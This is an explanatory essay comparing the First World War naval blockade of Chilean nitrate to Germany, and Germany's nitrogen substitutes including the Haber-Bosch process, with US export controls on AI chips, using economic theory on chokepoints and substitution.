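# The Haber process, the blockade of Germany, and controls on AI chips

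## What a chokepoint is, and how to tell whether one will hold

During the First World War, Britain and its allies used their navies to stop Germany's trade by sea. One of the goods they stopped was Chilean nitrate (sodium nitrate, or saltpetre), a salt mined in the desert of northern Chile. It was Germany's main raw material for explosives and supplied much of its fertilizer. Germany lost its supply in December 1914 but fought on for almost four years, even though an army cannot fight without explosives and the loss ought to have ended the war within a year or so.

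Germany could do so because its industry got nitrogen from three other sources. The Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen at high pressure over an iron catalyst, usually gets the credit, but it became the largest of the three only late in the war.

Since October 2022 the United States has attempted a different kind of cut-off. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, restricts sales to China of AI chips, which companies use to train and run AI models, and of the machines used to make those chips. The blockade and the chip rules both depend on a chokepoint, a stage of supply that few can provide and that buyers cannot quickly replace, so that whoever holds it can cut others off. Buyers can replace nearly anything given enough time, so a chokepoint holds only if they run out before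 they find a replacement.

### Why crops and explosives need the same element

Crops and explosives makers need fixed nitrogen, which is nitrogen in a compound such as ammonia or nitrate. They cannot use nitrogen gas, though it makes up 78% of the air, because a triple bond, one of the strongest in chemistry, holds the two atoms of each molecule together.

Plants use nitrogen to build proteins and chlorophyll. Their roots take it up from the soil, and every harvest removes some from the field. Bacteria on the roots of clover and beans put some back and manure returns more, but by 1914 German farmers also relied on bought fertilizer. A field that gets too little nitrogen still produces a crop, but a smaller one.

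Explosives need nitrogen for a different reason. Chemists make TNT by treating toluene, a liquid obtained from coal tar, with nitric acid. The acid attaches three groups, each made of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms, to each toluene molecule. The resulting molecule contains both fuel (carbon and hydrogen) and oxygen, so it needs no air to burn. When it detonates, its atoms rearrange almost instantly into gases, including ordinary nitrogen. Re-forming nitrogen's very strong triple bond releases a great deal of heat, and the hot, expanding gas does the damage. Making the propellant that drives a shell out of a gun also requires nitric acid.

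Before 1914 manufacturers made nitric acid chiefly by heating Chilean nitrate with sulphuric acid. Chemists also knew how to make it by passing ammonia and air over a platinum catalyst and absorbing the resulting gases in water. So a country with enough ammonia, and enough plant to convert it, could do without Chilean nitrate. The Haber-Bosch process had a rival for fixing nitrogen, the cyanamide process. A furnace heats calcium carbide in nitrogen gas, and steam then turns the product into ammonia.

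### How an AI chip comes about

Engineers at a firm such as Nvidia design an AI chip by using specialised software to work out how tens of billions of tiny switches should connect. They then send the layout to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Nvidia owns no fabs.

The fab builds the chip up in layers. For each layer, machines lay down a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive material, project a pattern onto the coating and etch the pattern into the film. The projection step, called lithography, limits how small the switches can be. Light of a shorter wavelength prints finer lines, so fabs use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest patterns. An EUV machine produces this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Air and glass both absorb the light, so the machine directs it through a vacuum with mirrors. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines.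 A wafer goes through many hundreds of steps and spends months in the fab.

Processors calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply them with data. Memory makers therefore stack memory chips, wire the layers together vertically, and sell the stack as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). During packaging, a factory sets the processor and several stacks of HBM side by side on a base with thousands of fine connections. The finished units go into servers, and thousands of servers are installed in a data centre, which provides the electricity, the cooling and the network that lets many chips work on one model.

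A government that wants to deny a rival this computing power can act at any of these stages, and its choice affects how long the denial lasts. A rival that can't buy finished chips can try to make its own, but if lithography machines are withheld too, it must first learn to build those. Data centres leave another gap, because a customer can rent computing power on chips in another country. This is called remote access, and it sends only data across the border.

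### Blockades, export controls and refusals to sell

The economic historians Stephen Broadberry and Mark Harrison have compared cases of economic pressure from 1688 to the end of apartheid. Their paper *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?* (2025) reserves the term "economic warfare" for armed attack on an adversary's economy in wartime, by blockade, commerce raiding, bombing or sabotage. It uses "sanctions" for legal embargoes in peacetime, which civil authorities and courts enforce. Edward Fishman, a former American official whose book *Chokepoints* is reviewed in The Strategist's *Bookshelf* (2025), counts export controls and even tariffs as economic warfare. The narrower usage is more helpful for comparing 1914 with the present, because it matters so much who does the enforcing.

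Warships enforce a blockade by stopping merchant ships, including neutral ones, and taking off contraband, the goods that a state at war may seize because they serve the enemy. An export control is a legal ban or licence requirement on selling listed goods, services or know-how abroad. It binds only those the law can reach, so it is open to diversion, in which a buyer in a third country, or a front company, orders the goods and passes them on. Many of the listed goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The best-known precedent dates from the late 1940s, when the United States, Britain and other European countries began to withhold munitions and dual-use equipment from the communist states. Broadberry and Harrison summarise a study of that embargo, which found observable but rather small effects, much smaller than the damage those states did to themselves through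 central planning.

A supplier can also refuse to sell. In the American Civil War, the Confederacy tried to coerce Britain by withholding its cotton, but failed because Britain could buy cotton elsewhere. Russia withheld gas in 2022, cutting deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany to 40% of capacity in June, then to about 20%, and to nothing at the end of August.

Germany's loss of nitrate fits none of the peacetime patterns. Chile was neutral and willing to sell, but Britain controlled the shipping route. The United States controls AI chips at the source, through its authority over the firms that design them and the firms that build the machines used to make them, without stopping ships bound for Shanghai.

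Broadberry and Harrison doubt that economic pressure can do much alone. None of their cases shows immediate success, and they find no long war that economic warfare could have won unaided. They think peacetime sanctions worked only where some other force, usually readiness for war, kept the target from escaping the pressure. A target can also respond with violence. The United States restricted Japan's supplies of oil and iron, without the military strength to back the restrictions, before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

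### Power over network hubs

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that one country can hold a chokepoint because of the shape of economic networks. Dealings between banks, firms or computers concentrate in a few hubs that almost everybody has to go through. Liberal theorists of globalization had expected connections to spread out evenly, so that everyone would depend on everyone else. Farrell and Newman give three reasons for the concentration: newcomers connect to points that already have many connections, a service becomes more useful as more people use it, and firms at the centre learn more than firms at the edge. Businesses build the hubs for efficiency, and governments later discover that they can use them.

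Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. A state with authority over a hub like this can read what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, and can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

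A state can use either power only if it has laws and agencies that can compel the hub to obey; having the hub on its territory is not enough. The United States and its European allies had these for SWIFT, as long as they agreed with each other. The United States could also listen in on internet traffic, but Farrell and Newman argue that it had no domestic institutions through which it could order companies to cut other countries off. When several states share the hubs, any one of them can undermine the others' policy.

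The theory does not apply to oil, which has many sellers and trades on a liquid market, so there is no single point to seize. A hub also loses power once people fear its use. Before 1914 Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by working on wireless. In 2018, four years before the AI chip controls, the United States barred the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from buying American components. Farrell and Newman report that this appears to have led the Chinese government to consider building its own chip factories. Their two detailed cases concern messages, however, and rerouting messages is easier than copying a lithography machine. The theory explains who holds a chokepoint, but how long they can hold it depends on economics.

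### Essential goods and essential uses

The American economist Mancur Olson made the most useful argument on that point in the early 1960s, and Harrison has since developed it, later with Broadberry. Olson started from the American air raids of August to October 1943, which wrecked much of the ball-bearing industry around Schweinfurt, where Germany had about half its capacity. Tanks, trucks and aircraft all need bearings, so Allied analysts expected German arms production to stall. Harrison recounts in a VoxEU column on Olson that the raids had almost no effect on war production. German manufacturers switched to plain bearings in the many places where these would do, kept ball bearings for machines that could not run without them, and rebuilt the lost capacity at scattered sites.

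Olson found the same with British food. Before the Second World War Britain imported nearly two-thirds of its calories. By 1942 German submarines and the shortage of shipping had halved food imports from their rate in the first nine months of the war, yet the calories each person ate hardly changed. People ate more bread and potatoes and fewer luxuries, and farmers ploughed up more land. Olson wrote that "the type of use" separates a necessity from a luxury. In this view no good is essential in itself, and people can meet most essential needs in several ways. Economists call this substitution, in a broad sense that includes finding another source, switching to another material, or using less elsewhere.

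Broadberry and Harrison argue that cutting off supplies can be useful even when the target finds substitutes, because each substitution takes labour and machinery from other work, and the easiest ones are used first. A country runs down its stocks, then gives up the least valuable uses of the scarce material, then turns to worse materials and more expensive plants. If they are right, a cut-off will look like a failure at first, and the damage will build up later, out of sight. Economic pressure therefore has no time to matter in a quick war, and Harrison (2020), in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy*, sees no point in it if the war will end before the attacked industries' output could have been turned into weapons.

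The Russian gas cut-off put numbers on the idea. The chief executive of BASF, the German chemical company, had warned that losing the gas could destroy the economy. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, explain with a standard formula why they had expected otherwise. In a simplified form it reads

Y = [a·g^(−k) + (1 − a)]^(−1/k), where k = (1 − σ)/σ.

Here Y is national output as a share of its former level, g is the share of the gas that still arrives, and a is the weight of gas in the economy, about 1% for Germany. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms change their mix of inputs. At σ = 0.05, a 1% rise in the relative price of gas leads them to use 0.05% less of it relative to other inputs. If σ were exactly zero, a 20% loss of gas would reduce output by 20%, because workers and machines would stand idle without it. At σ = 0.05, output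 falls by 2.7%, or by 4.5% if a is 2%.

A little flexibility absorbs a moderate cut very well but a deep one badly. If the loss of gas in the formula is 50% instead of 20%, and nothing else changes, output falls by about 36%.

The effect on Germany was mild. Gas use fell by about a fifth between July 2022 and March 2023, and output in chemicals, glass and similar industries fell by up to 20%, but total industrial production declined only slightly. The economy shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022, whereas studies for trade unions and business associations had forecast losses of 6% to 12%. Moll and colleagues were judging their own prediction here. Germany also found other sellers of gas, so the episode did not test a complete cut-off. It still supports two of their general points. The first is that substitution gets easier with time. Firms could not convert glass furnaces from gas to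 oil overnight, but some did so within months. The second is that a buyer who lacks an input can sometimes import the product made from it. German firms could import ammonia instead of buying gas to make it, much as a company without AI chips can rent computing power abroad.

All of this assumes that scarcity raises prices and that people have reason to respond to them. The economist Tarek Hassan (2023) made this point about the gas forecasts in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, adding that there are plenty of examples of bad policy. A government that holds down the price of a scarce good and rations it clumsily can waste much of its economy's flexibility.

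Olson limited his argument to rich economies, where people can give up many trivial uses of any good, and to partial interruptions, which leave enough for the vital uses. His counter-example was German motor and aviation fuel in 1944. Germany was already making oil from coal to replace imports, it lost the Romanian oilfields in August, and bombing of the synthetic oil plants pushed supply permanently below consumption.

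The argument can also fail where nobody knows a substitute. Germany, Italy and Japan spent the 1930s cutting their imports to prepare for a blockade, and Broadberry and Harrison observe that this left them importing mostly what they could not produce at home at any price. They traded less but were more vulnerable to each further loss. Even a known substitute is of little help if the plant takes three years to build and the stock lasts one. The argument can also fail when essential needs keep growing. Olson's essential uses were a small part of a large peacetime consumption. If those uses grow, as the demand for shells did after 1914 and the demand for AI computing does now, they can exceed everything freed up by cutting other uses.

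### A test of stock against building time

These considerations suggest a rough test, which is original to this reference. Let S be the stock of the good, M the monthly need and D the monthly supply that still arrives. If M is larger than D, the stock lasts S/(M − D) months. The control causes a shortage if the stock runs out before a replacement can be built.

Suppose a country holds 60,000 tonnes of some material, needs 10,000 tonnes a month and still receives 4,000 a month. Its stock will last 60,000/6,000 = 10 months. If a replacement plant takes 15 months to build, the country will be 6,000 tonnes short in each of the last five months.

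Small changes in need or supply change the answer a lot. If the government stops the less important uses and brings the need down to 8,000 tonnes a month, the stock lasts 15 months, which is just long enough. If smugglers also bring in another 1,000 tonnes a month, it lasts 20 months. But if the need starts at the original 10,000 tonnes and grows by 500 tonnes every month, the stock runs out in the eighth month, and the plant has to be larger as well.

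M is the figure most likely to mislead. Harrison (2023) relates in *Economic Warfare* that Ivan Bloch, a banker whose book on future war appeared in the 1890s, did a similar calculation for food and concluded that England would run out after three months of war. He had in effect treated peacetime consumption as need. By Olson's reasoning, M should cover only the uses that people cannot give up or meet in another way. Outsiders rarely know that number, and D is hardly easier to find because smugglers keep their trade secret.

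Moll and colleagues made a comparable calculation for gas. Germany's storage was about 65% full at the end of the winter of 2022/23. If Russian deliveries had stopped at the end of March 2022 instead of continuing into the summer, and consumption had been unchanged, storage would still have been about 25% full. Germany could therefore have given up Russian gas five months before Russia cut it off.

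M has to be defined differently for AI chips. A chip keeps computing for years, unlike the nitrogen in a shell, which is used only once, so a country that can no longer buy chips still has the ones it has installed. For chips, M is the number a country needs to add each month, which depends heavily on how fast its rivals are adding theirs.

The same questions apply to nitrate, fuel, chips and rare earths. Did one side cut off the good, the machine that makes it, or the route? What could the other side substitute, and how fast? Who kept supplying the other side, whether neutral merchants, smugglers or allies with something to sell? Who retaliated, and with what? Who bore the burden? Broadberry and Harrison found that governments under attack protected their armies and supporters and passed the burden to everyone else, and could keep doing so until civilians had nothing left to give up.

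## The blockade and Chilean nitrate, 1914 to 1918

Germany used about 222,500 tonnes of fixed nitrogen in 1913, and slightly more than half of it came by sea from Chile. *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* (Travis, 2015) gives a breakdown that the German newspaper *Frankfurter Zeitung* printed in 1919.

| Source | Tonnes of nitrogen, 1913 | Share |
|---|---|---|
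| Chilean nitrate | 116,000 | 52% |
| Ammonia from gasworks | 92,000 | 41% |
| Cyanamide process | 6,000 | 3% |
| Norwegian nitrate | 4,500 | 2% |
| Haber-Bosch process | 4,000 | 2% |
| Total | 222,500 | 100% |

Coal gives off ammonia when heated, and gasworks sold this ammonia as fertilizer. The Haber-Bosch figure is so small partly because the first plant started up only in September 1913.

Fehr (2015), in *Energie für den Krieg*, puts German dependence on foreign nitrogen lower, at 43% or more. He assumes that German industry produced at full capacity and exported nothing. Both estimates describe peacetime, when farmers used most of the nitrate and the army needed very little.

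Chile won the nitrate deserts from Peru and Bolivia in a war that ended in 1883. According to *Nitrate* (Bastias Saavedra, 2014), it still produced more than half of the world's nitrogen in 1913. Germany was its largest customer and took about a third of the nitrate exports.

### Ostwald's warning and the missing stockpile

In the summer of 1903, the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald warned in a German newspaper that if two great powers went to war and one could stop exports from Chile's few harbours, the other would be "almost incapable of fighting". He had filed a patent the year before on the platinum method he had developed for making nitric acid from ammonia, so he had an interest in alarming people, but his reasoning was sound.

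The book *Trade in War* describes how, from 1912, German planners assumed that Britain would blockade the North Sea and ignore the rights of neutral ships. They expected to lose even the trade that passed through neutral neighbours. A Finance Ministry report concluded that only stockpiles could counter a blockade. Yet Germany went to war with almost no economic precautions and without a nitrate reserve large enough for a long war.

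Cost was one reason the government had not built up stocks before the war. The Reich Finance Administration considered a plan to buy stocks during a political crisis but rejected it as infeasible. Planners also expected a short war and worried mainly about food. When the military members of the Economic Mobilization Committee asked to discuss how to organise industry, the chairman postponed the subject until the committee had dealt with food. The government had no statistics on industrial raw materials, so it asked the industries themselves, and the chemical industry said its materials would last three weeks at most.

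Officials thought the true figure was somewhat better, because factories would use less as they lost foreign customers and their workers joined the army. That assumption may have been reasonable for textiles, but it was badly wrong for explosives. Fehr estimates that by the end of 1914, with the armies in trenches, the need for munitions was four to six times what planners had expected.

### How the supply stopped

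Germany's merchant ships disappeared from the oceans within a week of the outbreak of war. Of about 1,500 ships, the Allies captured 245, 1,059 sat in neutral ports, and 221 could sail only in the Baltic (Kramer, 2020, *Naval Blockade (of Germany)*). The Allies also cut Germany's overseas telegraph cables. German nitrate importers had to find neutral ships and had trouble contacting sellers.

A German squadron under Admiral Maximilian von Spee interrupted nitrate shipments from Chile, and on 1 November 1914 it defeated a British force near the Chilean port of Coronel. Spee then decided to raid the Falkland Islands, where British battle cruisers sank almost his whole squadron on 8 December.

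Travis dates the end of Germany's direct supply to the Falklands battle. But little nitrate can have reached Germany after August, and Kramer attributes the loss to the confinement of its merchant fleet. The Dominion, a New Zealand newspaper, reported in *The Pressure of the Naval Blockade* (1915) that the trade did not stop completely at first and that British warships seized several cargoes bound for Germany. By Bastias Saavedra's figures, Germany took 23% of Chile's exports in 1914 and none in later war years. Most of the 1914 cargoes presumably sailed before the war began. The battle may have mattered more to the Allies, because it made the route safe for their nitrate ships.

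At the European end, the Royal Navy guarded the exits from the North Sea. The Admiralty had chosen this "distant blockade" in 1913 because mines, torpedoes, submarines and coastal guns had made it too dangerous to patrol outside German harbours. Ships based at Dover controlled the Channel without much difficulty. In the north, the Tenth Cruiser Squadron, with eight ships at first and later forty, patrolled the waters between Scotland, Norway and Iceland. Winter storms and submarine raids battered its old cruisers so badly that the navy replaced them with lightly armed merchant ships.

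### Contraband and the order of March 1915

Contraband rules limited what the British navy could seize from neutral ships. Britain's first contraband list, in August 1914, had two classes. Absolute contraband meant goods for use in war, such as arms and explosives. Conditional contraband included food and fuel, which the navy could seize only if they were on their way to the enemy's armed forces. The distinction was awkward for nitrate, which could be used to make either fertilizer or explosives. A longer list of 23 December 1914 added more of the materials used to make explosives.

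In February 1915 Germany declared the seas around the British Isles a military area, and its submarines began sinking merchant ships there without warning. Britain and France responded by no longer distinguishing between kinds of goods, and a British order of 11 March 1915 directed the navy to stop everything going to or coming from Germany. This was in effect a blockade, but the Allies avoided the word in public because a lawful blockade required ships stationed outside the enemy's ports. A British memorandum argued that such a patrol would have achieved nothing anyway, because German commerce would have moved freely through neutral ports.

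Patrols sent the ships they stopped to Kirkwall in Orkney, and later also to Lerwick or Stornoway. Customs officers there recorded the cargo and its origin, destination, owner and intended recipient, and telegraphed the details to London. A contraband committee then decided whether to release the ship, unload part of the cargo, or send both the ship and its cargo to a prize court, which ruled on captured property.

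No navy could search every ship bound for Europe, so the blockade depended on knowing which ones to stop. Consuls, clerks and paid observers in the United States and other neutral countries collected copies of ships' manifests and information about merchants, banks and insurers. Officials in London used this material to identify suspicious cargoes and to estimate how much was still getting through. Kramer considers this work a neglected part of the history, and he is probably right, given how much the patrols depended on it.

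In February 1916 the British government created a Ministry of Blockade. This gave the Foreign Office control of a policy that the Admiralty and much of the press wanted to make harsher. By then, bargaining with neutral governments mattered as much as patrolling, and a clumsy seizure could have pushed Sweden or the Netherlands into the war on Germany's side.

### The leak through neutral ports

German leaders had expected Britain to close the neutral routes at once, and were surprised to find them open. New York exported $90.7 million of goods to Germany from August 1913 to September 1914, and $5.8 million in the same period a year later. Over the same time, its exports to Denmark, Norway and Sweden rose from $20 million to $104 million, an increase nearly equal to the fall in exports to Germany.

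This close match suggests that most of the trade was rerouted through Scandinavia, but it does not prove it, because the Scandinavians may also have been replacing goods they used to buy from countries now at war. Historians still disagree about how much the Scandinavians re-exported, and one, Greg Kennedy, thinks the Admiralty exaggerated the amount.

Dutch farmers sold their own produce to Germany, and the Netherlands bought food overseas to replace it. Inspectors could do little about this trade because the imported food did not need to cross the German border. In the first half of 1916, the Netherlands sent Germany food worth 5 million gold marks every day, perhaps 28.5% of all German imports by value. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told a secret meeting of politicians that Germany would have lost the war early that year without imports from the neutrals.

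The Allies eventually found a remedy that did not require tracing cargoes. At a conference in Paris in June 1915, the French proposed limiting neutral countries' imports to pre-war levels. Agreements along these lines followed with the Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden. A quota works against both kinds of leak, since a country that sells its own food to Germany can no longer import more to replace it. But the pre-war level was generous, and the Dutch trade of early 1916 came after the first agreements. The British did not persuade the Dutch to limit their exports to Germany as well until the autumn of 1916.

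American entry into the war in April 1917 closed most of the remaining gaps in the blockade. The United States had been the neutral whose trading rights were riskiest for Britain to ignore, and it had supplied many of the goods that still reached Germany. From July it imposed an almost total embargo on the Netherlands, and in 1918 Dutch food exports to Germany dwindled to nothing.

Nitrate did not reach Germany through neutral countries as food did. Fehr finds that Germany's imports of it from Chile stopped completely, which left captured stocks and small amounts of other nitrogen compounds made in neighbouring countries. Switzerland, which had bought most of its nitrate through Germany, imported 2,699 tonnes in 1913 and 140 tonnes in 1915, so it had none to pass on. Dutch farmers could sell food they had produced themselves, but no European neutral mined nitrate, and any country that received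 some needed it for its own fields and army.

### How long the stock could last

With no nitrate arriving, Germany's position depended on its stock and on how fast its explosives makers used it. Each molecule of TNT contains three nitrogen atoms, and each molecule of sodium nitrate supplies one. The molecular weights are about 227 for TNT and 85 for sodium nitrate, so a tonne of TNT needs at least

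3 × 85 / 227 = 1.12 tonnes of sodium nitrate.

Travis estimates that the German army needed at least 12,000 tonnes of explosives a month in late 1914. If all of it had been TNT, making it would have taken about 13,500 tonnes of nitrate a month. When the Belgian army retreated from Antwerp, it left the Germans more than 20,000 tonnes of nitrate, enough for about six weeks at this rate.

The real need was higher because commercial nitrate is not pure, factories lose some acid, and guns use propellant as well as shells. In November 1914 alone, the explosives industry required 20,000 tonnes of nitrate. German officials planning new nitric acid plants that autumn set a target of 4,300 tonnes of nitrogen a month, equivalent to about 26,000 tonnes of sodium nitrate.

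Estimates of the other stocks are harder to reconcile. Fritz Haber, the chemist behind the Haber-Bosch process, was working for the War Ministry by late 1914 and believed the nitrate in hand came to around 14,000 tonnes. It is unclear whether he included what was left from Antwerp. If he did not, the total was about 34,000 tonnes. The table shows how many weeks each stock would last at each rate of use.

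| Stock | 13,500 tonnes a month | 20,000 tonnes a month | 26,000 tonnes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 tonnes (Haber's estimate alone) | 5 weeks | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 20,000 tonnes (Antwerp alone) | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 34,000 tonnes (both) | 11 weeks | 7 weeks | 6 weeks |

Even the best-case estimate is under three months. The first of the new acid plants opened in February 1915, and the plants did not reach their combined target until December. On these figures, the German army should have run out of shells in the first half of 1915.

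It did not. In his analysis of the nitrate held in Germany, Fehr concludes that the new plants started up just in time, a few months before the last Chilean reserves would have run out. That implies a much larger stock, because explosives makers would have needed about 108,000 tonnes, less whatever the first plants contributed, to cover even the minimum need from October 1914 to the following May.

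Fertilizer probably explains much of the gap. In 1913 Germany imported 750,000 tonnes of Chilean nitrate, or 62,500 tonnes a month, mostly for farms. If the government could seize a single month's worth from warehouses and barns, it had enough for more than four months of TNT. The War Raw Materials Office, which the Prussian War Ministry set up in August 1914, ordered seizures of materials in its first weeks. Haber may have been counting only what the explosives makers held. This is a guess, but it fits Mancur Olson's argument about essential uses, because the army could take nitrate from farmers, whose peacetime consumption was far larger than its own.

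Outsiders had little chance of working this out. The Evening Post's *Shortage of Saltpetre* (1914), a cable report in a New Zealand newspaper, said that the German authorities had confiscated an issue of the North German Gazette. The issue contained resolutions by the Chamber of Agriculture in Brandenburg saying that the saltpetre shortage was endangering ammunition production. An Allied reader could reasonably have concluded that Germany was close to defeat.

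Bastias Saavedra cites the historian Gerd Hardach's judgement that without synthetic nitrogen, Germany would have run short of munitions and lost the war by 1915. If Fehr is right about the reserves, that is plausible, though the date could be off by some months. The Antwerp stock would then also look important, because six weeks' supply, though very little in a four-year war, was a significant part of a margin of only a few months.

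### The dispute over a fast blockade

Ostwald had imagined a cut-off that would disarm a country quickly. Whether the British ever planned economic warfare that fast is disputed. In *Planning Armageddon*, the naval historian Nicholas Lambert describes the blockade as a hasty and largely ineffective improvisation. Lambert says the Admiralty had instead planned to use Britain's hold on banking, communications and shipping to bring down the world's trading system, and the German war effort with it. According to *When the world's at stake*, a review of the book in War on the Rocks, the government began to carry out this plan in August 1914 but drew back when ministers saw how much damage it would do to everyone else.

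Kramer rejects this. He calls the evidence for a fast plan sparse and says that Lambert ignores most of the documents. A British memorandum of 1905 stated that a blockade would do Germany considerable harm but would take time, and most historians have shared that view. Kramer also objects that Lambert leaves out early 1916 to late 1918, when the blockade was tightest, and so presents it as a failure. The historian John Coogan reached similar conclusions in a long critique in 2015.

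Kramer has the stronger argument about the blockade as a whole. The blockade was slow, despite the Admiralty's earlier hopes, and did not close the Dutch route until 1917. Nitrate doesn't fit either side's argument well, because the Allies cut off almost all of Germany's supply within about four months without wrecking the world economy.

Kramer also questions how much of Germany's lost trade was due to the blockade. By 1918 German imports had fallen to about a fifth of their pre-war volume, but Germany had gone to war with many of the countries that supplied it. Almost half of its oil-seeds, for example, had come from the British Empire. The Allies refused to sell to Germany, so warships did not have to intercept those cargoes.

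The same was true of the exports that paid for imports. Germany exported about 10 billion marks of goods in 1913, including 5.7 billion to countries that were at war with it by 1917. Exports fell to roughly a quarter of their former level, and Kramer attributes about half of the fall to the loss of these customers. The blockade accounts for part of the rest, and so does the war economy, because factories working for the army had little to spare for foreign buyers. His argument also bears on the hunger in German cities, which had domestic as well as foreign causes.

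It applies much less to nitrate. Chile would have gone on selling, so here Allied sea power really did cause the loss.

### The Allies' own need for nitrate

The Allies also used Chilean nitrate to make explosives, and most of them had put less effort than Germany into replacing it. About a fifth of Chile's nitrate exports went into powder and explosives before 1914, and almost four-fifths during the war. Exports peaked at nearly 3 million tonnes in 1916. The United States took 22% of them in 1915 and 57% in 1918, by which time it was the largest buyer.

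This left the Allies exposed to the kind of attack they were making on Germany. Spee's squadron had shown this in 1914, and submarines were a longer-lasting threat. Late in 1916 the chief of the German Admiralty Staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, made a calculation much like the stock test. He argued that if submarines sank 600,000 tons of shipping a month, fear would keep at least two-fifths of neutral ships away from Britain. He calculated that after five months British sea traffic would be down by 39% and Britain would have to ask for peace.

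German submarines sank an average of about 630,000 tons of shipping a month in the first four months of their campaign, which began in February 1917. Admiral John Jellicoe, the head of the Royal Navy, warned the war cabinet in April that disaster was certain. According to a story that may be invented, a member of that cabinet asked his neighbour at dinner at about this time what this nitrate was that everybody was making such a fuss about.

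Holtzendorff correctly predicted the sinkings but not what would follow. The British began sending merchant ships in convoys protected by warships, and 99.1% of the 16,693 ships that sailed to or from Britain in convoy arrived safely. Britain also grew more of its own food and rationed what it had. The Allies never lost access to Chilean nitrate.

The American government still spent about $100 million on plants to fix nitrogen for explosives and poison gas, as a substitute for Chilean nitrate, according to the article *Nitrogen Its Fixation Its Uses in Peace and War*. The plants were idle when the article was written, after the war.

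## How Germany replaced the nitrate: coke ovens, cyanamide and the Haber-Bosch process

Once nitrate stopped arriving from Chile, German explosives makers had a few months to switch to nitric acid made from ammonia. In 1914 Germany had three sources of ammonia, but only coke ovens and gasworks supplied much. It also had almost no capacity to turn ammonia into nitric acid, which in the first year of the war was a more dangerous shortage than the limited supply of ammonia.

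### Ammonia from coke ovens

Coal contains 1 or 2% nitrogen, left over from the plants that formed it. When a coke oven or a gasworks heats coal without air, part of this nitrogen comes off as ammonia, along with gas and tar. The operators wash the ammonia out with water, or catch it in sulphuric acid to make the fertilizer ammonium sulphate:

2NH₃ + H₂SO₄ → (NH₄)₂SO₄

This takes little extra equipment, but a tonne of coal yields only 2 or 3 kilograms of ammonia. Output therefore depends on how much coke the ironworks need, because nobody would heat coal on that scale for the ammonia alone. Travis (2015), in *The Synthetic Nitrogen Industry in World War I*, reports a September 1916 letter from the office of Paul von Hindenburg, the new chief of the German general staff, which put coke-oven ammonia production at 8,000 tonnes a month. The ovens must have heated roughly 3 million tonnes of coal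 a month to produce that much. The army expected no further increase.

### The cyanamide process

The Berlin chemists Adolph Frank and Nikodem Caro began the work that led to the cyanamide process in the 1890s, while they were looking for a better way to make cyanide for gold mines. Making ammonia this way takes three steps:

CaO + 3C → CaC₂ + CO

CaC₂ + N₂ → CaCN₂ + C

CaCN₂ + 3H₂O → CaCO₃ + 2NH₃

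To make calcium cyanamide, workers first heated lime and coke to around 2,000°C in an electric furnace, producing calcium carbide. They packed the carbide into a drum with a carbon rod down the middle, let in pure nitrogen and ran a current through the rod. The carbide nearest the rod took up nitrogen first, and the reaction spread outwards. After about 25 hours the workers switched off the current, and some ten hours later they took out a grey-black block of calcium cyanamide. Farmers could spread ground cyanamide on their fields, and factories treated cyanamide with steam to make ammonia.

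The equipment for making cyanamide was fairly simple, and by 1914 German firms had several years' experience with it. But the process needed a lot of labour and electricity. Men broke up the lime, the coke and the finished blocks with sledgehammers. The main pre-war works, at Trostberg in Bavaria, got its power from a river, but the big wartime works generated theirs by burning brown coal, a soft, low-grade coal. Shortages of coal and power later in the war reduced cyanamide output.

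Norway fixed nitrogen in a third way, by blowing air through an electric arc and absorbing the resulting gases in water. This made nitric acid without ammonia, but it took four to five times as much power as the cyanamide process. The Norwegian company Norsk Hydro sold to both sides. The French armed forces received more than half of its output and Germany received at most 13%. One German firm built an arc plant during the war but closed it early in 1917, mainly because it could not get enough brown coal.

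### Pressure, heat and a catalyst

The Haber-Bosch process makes ammonia in a single step:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃ + heat

The double arrow means that ammonia forms and breaks up at the same time. The mixture settles where the two rates are equal. Four volumes of nitrogen and hydrogen make two of ammonia, so high pressure favours ammonia. Forming ammonia also gives off heat, so high temperature favours nitrogen and hydrogen.

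The best yield would therefore come from high pressure and low temperature, but cold nitrogen hardly reacts because of its triple bond. Heating speeds up the reaction but sharply reduces the yield. At 1,000°C and ordinary pressure, Haber got only 0.005% ammonia. A catalyst speeds up the forward and reverse reactions equally, so it cannot change the final share of ammonia at a given temperature, but it makes the reaction fast enough at lower temperatures, where the yield is higher. Haber calculated that 600°C and 200 atmospheres would give about 8% ammonia.

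Haber and his English assistant, Robert Le Rossignol, worked around this low yield by running the gas in a loop. They cooled the gas that left the catalyst, drew off the ammonia as a liquid, added fresh nitrogen and hydrogen, and sent the mixture round again. The hot outgoing gas warmed the cold incoming gas. The choice of temperature and pressure is still a compromise, and it depends on the catalyst. A better catalyst works at a lower temperature, which allows a lower pressure and reduces spending on strong steel and large compressors.

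In July 1909 Haber's team showed the apparatus to three visitors from BASF, which was then mainly a dye company. According to one account in Travis, a bolt gave way under the pressure, and Carl Bosch, the company's nitrogen specialist, went home before the team had repaired it. His colleague Alwin Mittasch stayed, and the next day he saw liquid ammonia appear. BASF decided to develop the method.

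Haber's best catalyst was osmium, a metal so rare that the world's stock came to a few kilograms. His second best, uranium, stopped working if traces of water or oxygen reached it. Mittasch's group built 24 small test units, each holding about two grams of catalyst, and ran them day and night. After more than two thousand tests, they settled on iron mixed with small amounts of other substances. In his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method* (1932), Bosch put the total over the following years at 20,000 tests.

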